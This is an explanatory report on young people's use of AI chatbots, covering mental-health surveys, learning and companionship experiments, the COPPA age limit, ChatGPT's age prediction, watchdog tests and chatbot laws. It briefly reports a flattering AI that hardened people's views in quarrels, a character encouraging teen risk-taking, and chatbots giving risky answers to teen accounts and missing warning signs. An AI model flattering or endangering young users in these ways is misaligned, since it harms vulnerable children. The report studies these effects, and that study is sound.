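Larger surveys have looked at why young people use AI as well as how often. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American nonprofit that works to prevent youth suicide, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students from 21 schools and school districts between October 2025 and April 2026. Four in five used AI of some kind, and more than half used it for academic work. Nearly a third had asked it for advice on relationships or on solving problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship.

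Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. This doesn't necessarily mean they told it how they felt, because a student stressed about an essay may ask ChatGPT for help with the essay. High school students were more likely to use AI overall, but middle school students were more likely to use it when they felt this way.

Students who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or company, or when they were upset, had poorer mental health on average and were lonelier. They were also more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The foundation put that last finding in the headline of its October announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). An Education Week interview, Langreo's *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (2026), ties the link to some uses of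 AI rather than to AI use in general.

A history of suicidal thoughts can go back years, so some of these students probably had such thoughts before they used a chatbot. AI can't have been the original cause for them, but it could have eased or worsened the thoughts later.

The schools had all enrolled in the foundation's mental health programmes, so they don't represent the country. Schools with many struggling students may be more likely to enrol, which would raise the level of distress in the results. American middle schools mostly teach children aged 11 to 14, so the study includes older tweens but few or no 9- and 10-year-olds.

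The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, from about age 9 up, at four school boards in Ontario, Canada. The students answered anonymously at school, so they had less reason to hide things from a parent than children who answer at home. About 21 percent had used a chatbot for help with feelings or for relationship advice. Of these, 57.7 percent met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the other students.

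Serious problems were therefore about twice as common among students who used AI for emotional support. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering to other people, and use of AI for schoolwork, serious problems were only 26 percent more common. From a base of 29.2 percent, that increase would give a rate of about 37 percent rather than 57.7 percent.

The adjusted figure may not be a better estimate of AI's effect than the unadjusted one. If lonely children turn to chatbots, the researchers were right to adjust for loneliness. But if chatbots make children lonelier, and loneliness then makes them distressed, the adjusted figure leaves out part of the harm chatbots cause.

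In the Ottawa results, about 14,000 students met the criteria for serious emotional problems, and roughly 9,200 of them had not gone to a chatbot for support. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, says that seeking support from a chatbot may be a sign that a young person needs more human support, but that the study doesn't show that AI causes the distress. Parents who learn that their child confides in ChatGPT have a reason to ask how the child is, though children who don't confide in it may be just as unhappy.

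Studies of teenagers and adults find similar links. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI friends had not generally replaced human ones. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that, among 20,847 adults, daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression.

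The purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less of both and were less lonely. Curious people who already feel good may be more likely to use AI to learn, so the second result doesn't prove that learning with AI improves mood.

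### What young people say they get from it

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports on a national survey of 12- to 21-year-olds in early 2025. About 93 percent of those who had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous said it was at least somewhat helpful.

Another national survey, by the Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health, had less favourable results. It questioned more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12 percent had used AI for their mental health. About half of these users felt neutral or negative about the support they got, and one in three wished they had not used it, according to the Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*.

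The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because people can find a piece of advice helpful and later regret relying on its source. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that users often felt short-term relief, but this relief didn't consistently lead to good experiences over time. Bad experiences were more common when people used AI instead of other care than when they used it as part of wider support.

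Sixty-five percent of the users in that survey said they turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who didn't know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used it. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all, so comparing them with young people who have supportive parents would make the chatbot look harmful even if it did them some good.

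Chatbots can also point children towards other help. In the June AI census, 39 percent of the children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. The figure was 48 percent among those who were often or sometimes lonely. The chatbot did not necessarily fail the other children, since a child who talks about a quarrel with a friend may not need that information. The children were not asked whether they followed the suggestion.

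### Following the same people over time

Researchers can learn more about cause by questioning the same children at least twice. If a school measures distress and AI use in autumn and again in spring, two equations describe the changes:

distress in spring = *a* × distress in autumn + *b* × AI use in autumn

AI use in spring = *c* × AI use in autumn + *d* × distress in autumn

The important numbers are *b* and *d*. If two girls are equally distressed in autumn, and the one who uses AI much more is usually the more distressed by spring, *b* is above zero, which fits the idea that AI makes distress worse. If two girls use AI equally in autumn, and the more distressed one usually uses it more by spring, *d* is above zero, which fits the idea that distressed children seek out AI. Both ideas can be true.

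Nagata and colleagues found one study of this kind on adolescents, *AI Technology Panic* by Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024). It followed 3,843 Chinese students with an average age of about 13, which is closer to the tween age group than most research on the subject. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI (*d* was above zero), but dependence on AI did not predict worse anxiety or depression (*b* was not distinguishable from zero). Anxious or depressed students were more likely to use AI to escape their feelings or to find social contact, and these motives linked their anxiety and depression to later dependence.

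This is the best available evidence that distress comes first, but a value of *b* that can't be distinguished from zero could still be a small harmful effect. The study measured dependence, so it provides little evidence about children who use AI often without depending on it. The result may not hold for newer chatbots, which can have much longer and more personal conversations.

Repeated surveys don't rule out every hidden cause either. Suppose a boy's classmates start bullying him in September. He begins talking to a chatbot that month, the bullying continues, and by spring he is more distressed. In the equations, he would count as evidence that AI makes distress worse. Bad effects that last only a few days or take years to build also won't show up in surveys taken months apart.

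In adults, the link between chatbot use and loneliness depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt.

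A single question detects passing moods better than a broad scale does, but it is less reliable. Chatbot use might therefore affect how isolated people feel at the moment without changing how connected they are to others, or the finding could be due to chance because it rests on one imprecise question. Either way, the adult study is a reason not to conclude from the Chinese study that distress affects AI use but AI use doesn't affect distress.

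### Experiments on learning

An experiment avoids most of these problems. If researchers randomly choose which children use AI, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how lonely, able or hard-working they are. A later difference between the groups is very probably due to the AI.

The clearest experiment on harm to learning took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others could also use an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers and used teachers' notes on common mistakes.

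On the practice work, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. Then everyone took an exam on the same material without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. If the students without AI averaged 60 out of 100, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

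Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, so they had practised less than their marks suggested. The tutor largely prevented this, but it didn't improve exam results either. Good homework done with AI therefore isn't evidence that the child has learned the material.

Other experiments have found gains. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study, De Simone and colleagues used a lottery to offer secondary students in Nigeria places in a six-week after-school English programme, where they worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. At the end, students who had been offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than those who had not. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

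That is a large effect for six weeks, but the other students got no extra lessons, so some of the effect must come from the extra teaching time. Measuring how much the chatbot added would require a comparison with an equally long programme without AI.

Fewer experiments involve children under 13. In *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents to train children's curious question-asking skills*, Abdelghani and colleagues (2023) worked with 75 French pupils aged 9 and 10. A program gave the children prompts to help them think of questions about a text. Prompts written by an early language model worked about as well as those written by people. The study measured how children asked questions, not how much they learned at school.

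Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue With a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension*, had 117 children aged 3 to 6 listen to a story read by either a person or a talking program. Children understood more of the story when the reader stopped to ask questions and respond, and the benefit was similar for both kinds of reader. The researchers had written the program's questions for that story, so the result doesn't apply to a 10-year-old using an open-ended chatbot.

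Some children may benefit more than others. *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth*, a research summary from Children and Screens, notes that robot-assisted programmes may help autistic children, including with communication and attention. It adds that these programmes could also help children avoid social situations they find difficult.

Together, the experiments suggest that how the AI responds to a question matters more than whether a child uses AI. An ordinary chatbot that gives the answer can replace practice. An AI tutor that prompts the child to try first, or a teacher who sets the task, can prevent that.

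Students' opinions are a poor guide to these effects. MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND in which 67 percent of students from middle school to college said that more use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. They may be right, but they were giving a view about students in general. In the Turkish experiment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, even though their exam results were worse.

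### Experiments on companionship

The experiments on loneliness mostly involve adults. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than it did after watching videos online. In a week-long follow-up, participants again felt less lonely after each day's conversation.

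Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the improvement. A child who comes home upset could get the same relief, and there is no reason to dismiss it because the listener is a program. But the experiment was too short to show whether people who felt better after a conversation also had more friends or coped better a year later.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, describe a longer trial. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

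That finding doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. The trial randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk longer. On this point, the trial is no better at showing cause than a study that simply follows people over time. Everyone in the trial also used the chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better or worse off without one.

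Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to accept responsibility for it. They also cite an experiment in which adolescents took more risks when a computer character encouraged them to, and fewer when it discouraged them. Such a program can therefore influence a teenager for better or worse, depending on what its designers have it say.

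Applying the adult results to a 10-year-old requires a lot of guesswork, because an adult who talks to a chatbot for a month already knows how to make friends and settle arguments, while a child is still learning. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports that researchers there worry chatbots could disrupt how teenagers learn to handle relationships. They also think immediate, nonjudgmental advice could help emotional development. Both effects would take years to appear. Children may also be more easily influenced than adults, though most tweens use AI less often and have more adults around them.

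### Where the findings agree and where they clash

Every type of survey finds that young people who go to AI for emotional support are more distressed than those who don't, and the pattern extends from 9-year-olds in Ontario to adults. The Chinese study and one of the two measures in the adult study suggest that distress leads people to AI, so at least some of the link in the one-time surveys comes from unhappy children seeking help. These findings don't rule out that chatbots then make some of them worse.

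The clearest disagreement is about loneliness. People feel less lonely straight after talking to an AI companion, yet those who use companions more are lonelier, and one measure in the year-long study suggests that they become lonelier over time. Short-term relief could lead to long-term isolation if time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. Alternatively, people who are already lonely may seek out chatbots, which relieve their loneliness briefly but have no lasting effect. Neither a week-long experiment nor a survey can distinguish these two explanations.

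The evidence for an effect is stronger for learning than for well-being, and the benefits and harms are easier to separate. The Nigerian gain and the Turkish loss are compatible because the students used AI differently. However, both groups were of secondary school age. A 10-year-old still learning multiplication could lose more by skipping practice, or gain more from patient explanation.

A good trial with tweens would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of children needed in each of two groups is

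*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. An effect as large as the Nigerian one would need about 170 children per group. An effect of 0.1 on loneliness, which would be small for each child but important across millions of them, would need 1,600. Few parents would agree to a lottery that gave their 10-year-old an AI companion for a year. Researchers could more easily work with families whose children already use chatbots, and use a lottery to choose which of them get help to cut back.

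## The minimum age of 13 and how well it is enforced

The minimum age of 13 on the most popular chatbots comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), an American law that limits how websites and apps may collect personal information from children under 13. A company may accept younger children if it first gets their parents' consent, but many companies find it easier to exclude them.

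### What the privacy law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act through a rule that has applied since 2000. A company must get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or shares a child's personal information. It must also delete the information if a parent asks, and collect no more than it needs. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

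The rule applies to services aimed at children and to companies with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child under 13, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*. A general-purpose chatbot isn't aimed at children, so its maker's duties depend mostly on whether the company knows a user is under 13. This gives companies a reason to ask for a birth date, turn away anyone whose answer makes them under 13, and not check further. If an 11-year-old enters an earlier birth year, the company's records show that she is old enough.

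The FTC recently amended the COPPA rule for the first time since 2013. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* (Dupree and Bates, 2026). That was a week before Common Sense Media began collecting answers for the October census, so the results are weak evidence of the changes' effect. Companies now need a parent's separate consent to pass a child's data to third parties, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes COPPA rule* also lists new ways for parents to consent, including by text message.

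Another amendment explicitly adds biometric and government-issued identifiers to the information the rule protects. This complicates age checks, because a company that scans a 10-year-old's face or ID to find out her age may be collecting protected data.

The amendments left the age at 13. Congress had chosen that age because it considered younger children especially vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand what companies do with their data. Congress wasn't judging whether a 12-year-old should talk to a chatbot. The right age for that could be higher or lower, and it could differ between help with fractions and long conversations about feelings.

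### What the companies allow

Not every chatbot has a minimum age of 13. The table gives ChatGPT's rules as of October 2026 and the other chatbots' rules as of late 2025. Companies change these rules often, so some older entries may be out of date.

| Chatbot | Minimum age in the US | Arrangements for children and parents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | No accounts for under-13s; parents can link their account to a teen's |
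| Gemini | 13 | Under-13s can use it on a child account that a parent supervises |
| Claude | 18 | None |
| Meta AI | 13 | None for under-13s |
| Snapchat's My AI | 13 | None for under-13s; parents of teens can switch it off |
| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chats | Teens can use some other features |

Chatbots have different age limits, so it is misleading to refer to "the age limit". A 10-year-old can use Gemini with a parent's help without breaking the rules, but a 17-year-old isn't allowed to use Claude.

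OpenAI also requires a parent's permission for everyone under 18 but doesn't verify it when a teenager signs up, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Teenagers can choose whether to link their account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI asks users their age when they create an account, then uses software to estimate whether the answer is plausible. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals: the general topics a person talks about, when and how they use ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. For example, asking about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon would make a user look more like a minor.

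If the software predicts that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra restrictions announced in August 2026. An adult moved by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate.

The system is designed to separate people under 18 from adults, not to find children under 13. If a 10-year-old signs up as an adult and the system correctly identifies her as under 18, she gets the version for teenagers. That may protect her better, but it doesn't enforce the minimum age.

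OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. Two rates matter: how many minors the system misses, and how many adults it wrongly treats as minors. Suppose, to take an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system catches 90 percent of them and misjudges 5 percent of adults:

- Minors it catches: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Minors it misses: 100 − 90 = 10
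- Adults it misjudges: 0.05 × 900 = 45

A third of the people OpenAI moved to the teen version (45 of 135) would be adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so at these rates about 45 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. OpenAI could spare many of them by requiring stronger evidence before it moves an account, but it would then miss more children.

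Checks of faces and documents also work poorly around the age of 13. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from photographs in 2024, even the best was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of pictures. An error that large can make an 11-year-old look 14. A limit of 18 is easier to enforce than a limit of 13 because a 25-year-old who looks young can show a driving licence, while few 13-year-olds carry proof that they aren't 12.

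### Tests with accounts posing as minors

The largest recent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published on 7 October 2026. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts between July and September, about half of them before the teen version launched. They registered most accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and a few with an age of 19. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work.

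OpenAI disputed the findings. The table combines the main results with the company's replies to Axios, as reported by Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids*.

| What the testers tried | Size of the test | Result | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting like a young teenager on accounts registered as 19 | About 1,000 prompts over seven days | No account moved to the teen version | A prediction can take up to two weeks; users get some added protection meanwhile |
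| Discussing a crisis on new accounts linked to a parent's | More than a dozen accounts, for up to an hour each | No parent received an alert | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking |
| Sending prompts that called for a referral to outside help | 201 prompts on accounts registered as 13 | 74% of answers pointed to a hotline, professional or medical service, down from 77% before the launch | Its own larger data show that under-18s saw hotline information more often |

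The age test matters most for tweens, because children under 13 must enter a false age to open an account. Testers mentioned middle-school homework, summer camps and needing lifts from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the account stayed in the adult version.

The test was half as long as the two weeks that OpenAI says it may need, so it can't show that age prediction never works. The number of prompts also makes it look bigger than it was. OpenAI classifies accounts, not prompts, and the testers used only "several" accounts. If none of *k* accounts is caught, the highest catch rate that chance could plausibly hide is

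1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

Because the testers used only five accounts, they might have seen none caught even if the system was catching 45 percent of such accounts within a week.

The result conflicts with what OpenAI had led parents to expect. In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. It has very little information about an account that is a few days old. Yet OpenAI says that new users whose age it is still assessing get weaker protection than ChatGPT for Teens provides. A child who gives a false age may therefore use a less restricted version for two weeks even if the system works as intended.

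OpenAI also has a reason not to act on a single statement of age. Someone who types "I'm 13" may be a parent asking on a child's behalf or a novelist trying out dialogue. But several days of talk about locker combinations and puberty is stronger evidence of a user's age.

The dispute over parental alerts is harder to settle. OpenAI told the Institute that alerts work only once two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and added this to a help page. The Institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't publish separate results for the two groups. Accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics produced four alerts in all, two of them within an hour, so the feature works at least some of the time.

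Some protections held up well. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused explicit sexual role-play. After the launch, 94 percent of answers to the 201 crisis prompts encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult, up from 87 percent. The homework protections were weaker. When testers asked for finished assignments outside tutoring mode, ChatGPT usually suggested that mode first, but it completed all 80 assignments. Teenagers could also easily leave tutoring mode during study hours set by a parent, which OpenAI says is intentional.

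The two rounds of testing took place weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, so the Institute can't be sure that the teen version caused the differences. The Institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation, but its harsh rating is some evidence that it is independent of them.

None of the test accounts had a registered age under 13, but two findings still bear on younger children. Testers detected no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated 13- and 17-year-olds, so a 10-year-old using the teen version would get answers suited to much older students. Answers to the same set of mental health prompts had also become harder to read, rising on average from roughly an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one. Most American 10-year-olds are in fourth or fifth grade.

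Tests of products for younger children are rare. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated Gemini's version for under-13s "high risk". Other tests have used teenage accounts. In one that covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, Common Sense Media found that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In an earlier test by another watchdog group, ChatGPT answered risky questions even when fake teenage users mentioned their age, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. At the time, ChatGPT relied on the birthday a user typed in, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

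### Does the census show that age limits fail?

In her article for the Youth AI Safety Institute, Mann wrote that age gating "doesn't appear to be working among the general population", citing the finding that nearly half of tweens have used a chatbot or companion. She is probably right about ChatGPT, but the survey can't establish this, because tweens can use a chatbot in several ways without having to get past an age check.

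| How a 10-year-old might use a chatbot | Does it break the age rule? | What the survey would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| With a parent, on the parent's account | Not if the parent is the one using it | Was an adult using it with you? |
| On a child account, such as Gemini's | No | Did a parent set up the account for you? |
| In a tool that her school provides | No, if the school or a parent has given consent | Did you use it through a school account? |
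| On ChatGPT without signing in | Yes, but there is no account with her age on it | Were you signed in? |
| On her own account with a false birth date | Yes | What birth year did you or someone else enter? |

The survey would also have to ask which chatbot the child used, because the rules differ between chatbots. Parents may answer questions about accounts better, while children know more about what they do alone. The question about false birth dates is the hardest to ask, because a child answering near a parent may not admit to entering one, and the parent may have entered it.

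Common Sense Media notes in its June AI census that people can use ChatGPT without signing up. A child under 13 who does this is below the minimum age in OpenAI's terms, but she hasn't lied about her age. OpenAI also has no account history from which to estimate it, so better age prediction for accounts would do little about this kind of use.

Suppose that a share *f* of the tweens who have used AI did so only in ways that the rules allow. The share of all tweens who have broken a rule is then

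49 × (1 − *f*)

If *f* is a quarter, about 37 percent of tweens have broken a rule, and if it is a half, about 25 percent have. The figure would be below 10 percent only if *f* were about 80 percent or more, which seems unlikely for two reasons. The October census covered use in free time, which leaves out most use for school. ChatGPT, which has no accounts for under-13s, is also the most popular AI tool. In the June census, 40 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds named it as the one they used most, compared with 24 percent for all of Google's AI products together.

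If the age limit worked, use should also jump at 13, when children no longer have to lie about their age. The published figures rise steadily from age 9 to 13, but they omit age 12. Even with a figure for that age, only a very large jump would stand out, because with about 135 children of each age, the margin of error for the difference between 12- and 13-year-olds would be about 15 percentage points.

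Comparing chatbot use with use of AI search summaries in the June census is another way to check whether the age limit keeps tweens off chatbots. Children can see the summaries without signing up for anything, so the limit shouldn't affect how many have used them. If it kept many tweens away from chatbots, chatbot use should trail summary use by more among tweens than among young teens.

| Age | Have used AI search summaries | Have used a chatbot | Chatbot use as a share of summary use |
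|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 67% | 58% | 87% |
| 13 to 15 | 80% | 71% | 89% |
| 16 to 17 | 80% | 77% | 96% |

Compared with summaries, chatbots are almost as popular at ages 9 to 12 as at 13 to 15, which supports Mann. This evidence is only indirect, because children may choose chatbots and come across summaries for different reasons. The limit could also affect how often tweens use chatbots rather than whether they have ever tried one. The census counts a 10-year-old who tried ChatGPT once as a user, even if she stopped because a parent told her she was too young.

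Common Sense Media lists both chatbots and social media as products for older users that are already popular with children under 13. Social media companies have also generally set their minimum age at 13 because of COPPA, and have long relied on birth dates that users enter themselves.

### American law in late 2026

States have moved faster than Congress. By November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills during the year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The tracker's late August edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 laws already signed in 15 states, some of them in earlier years. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* adds two from Tennessee. Not all of these laws are specifically about children.

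The first laws mostly required companies to tell users they were talking to AI and to respond safely when someone mentioned suicide, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The 2026 bills go further and cover age checks, content for minors and the use of minors' data. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require companies to offer tools to parents of account holders under 18, according to Inside Privacy's *State and federal developments in minors’ privacy in 2026* (2026). California's law from September limits how long minors may talk to chatbots.

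Laws that require companies to protect minors don't always require them to find out which users are minors. In February, AVPA's *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an overview by a trade association of age-verification companies, noted that no state required age checks on everyone who uses general AI tools. The laws then in force relied on a company's actual knowledge that a user was a minor, which is also COPPA's standard and has the same weakness. States have passed many laws since, so the overview may no longer be accurate for every state.

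Some states want to move age checks to the app store or the device. A parent could set the child's age once, and every app would receive it. Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists this approach as one of four main kinds of state law on children's online safety. But several of these laws have not taken effect on schedule, and the title of Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes the year's laws as "Enacted—Then Delayed".

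Toys with built-in chatbots matter more for tweens than for teenagers, and an age limit on ChatGPT doesn't stop a parent from buying one for an 8-year-old. By late August, one chamber of California's legislature had passed a bill on toys that contain a companion chatbot, and both chambers of New York's legislature had passed another.

In Congress, the House had passed the KIDS Act by late August and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, but none had become law. Senators introduced more bills over the summer, including the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive framework for child safety and privacy. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and bar companion chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according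 to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

How a law defines "chatbot" can matter as much as what it requires. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A law that covers only apps sold as companions would not apply to the general-purpose chatbots that most tweens use, even when a child talks to one as a friend.

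### Rules in other countries

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets children consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent from the age of 16, though each EU country may lower that age to as little as 13. A 2025 Italian law also requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. OpenAI's age checks are stricter in Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID.

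Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The ban doesn't cover ChatGPT, but it does cover Snapchat and therefore its chatbot, My AI. Separate codes require AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children.

### Bans, age checks and safer design

Supporters of a ban can argue that little is known about how chatbots affect children and that finding out would take a long time. A clear rule may also help parents who don't want to be the only ones saying no. Common Sense Media has supported a ban on AI companions for minors, and the Institute now wants teenagers off ChatGPT as well, at least for now.

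Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that bans would cut children off from useful tools. This objection is much stronger against a ban on all chatbots than against a ban on companion apps, because a maths tutor that gives hints has more to offer a 12-year-old than an app that plays a girlfriend or boyfriend. ChatGPT already excludes children under 13 on paper, and raising the age to 16 or 18 without better enforcement would mostly increase the number of children who break the rule.

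Better age checks would make a ban or a separate version for children more effective, but they would also burden adults, because a service can't identify children without checking everyone's age. People may have to hand over a selfie or an ID before they can ask a private question about their health, and trust a company they have never heard of to delete it. Checking age on the device would share less data, but many tweens use AI on a school device or a shared family one, and a tablet registered to a parent would show the parent's age.

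A third approach is to accept that children will use chatbots and make the products safer for them. Ambrose favours parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Some safeguards, such as directing people in a crisis to help, can apply to every user, so they protect even a 10-year-old who has lied about her age. Others, such as refusing romantic role-play, would frustrate adults if applied to everyone, so companies still need to know which users are children.

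It is hard to get both companies and children to comply. OpenAI released some of its features for teenagers more than four weeks after it announced them, and the Institute worries that parents will rely on protections that often don't work. Children can also switch to a less restricted product, so a version for under-13s would have to be good enough that they want to use it. The only one the Institute lists as having tested got a high-risk rating.

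Controls that depend on parents also work best for children whose parents are involved. In the Jed Foundation's survey, young people whose caregivers had not supported them were among the most likely to turn to AI for their mental health. Their parents may be the least likely to link an account or respond to an alert, and some of these young people may stop asking for help if they know a parent will hear about it. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects on civil-liberties grounds to writing parental controls into federal law.
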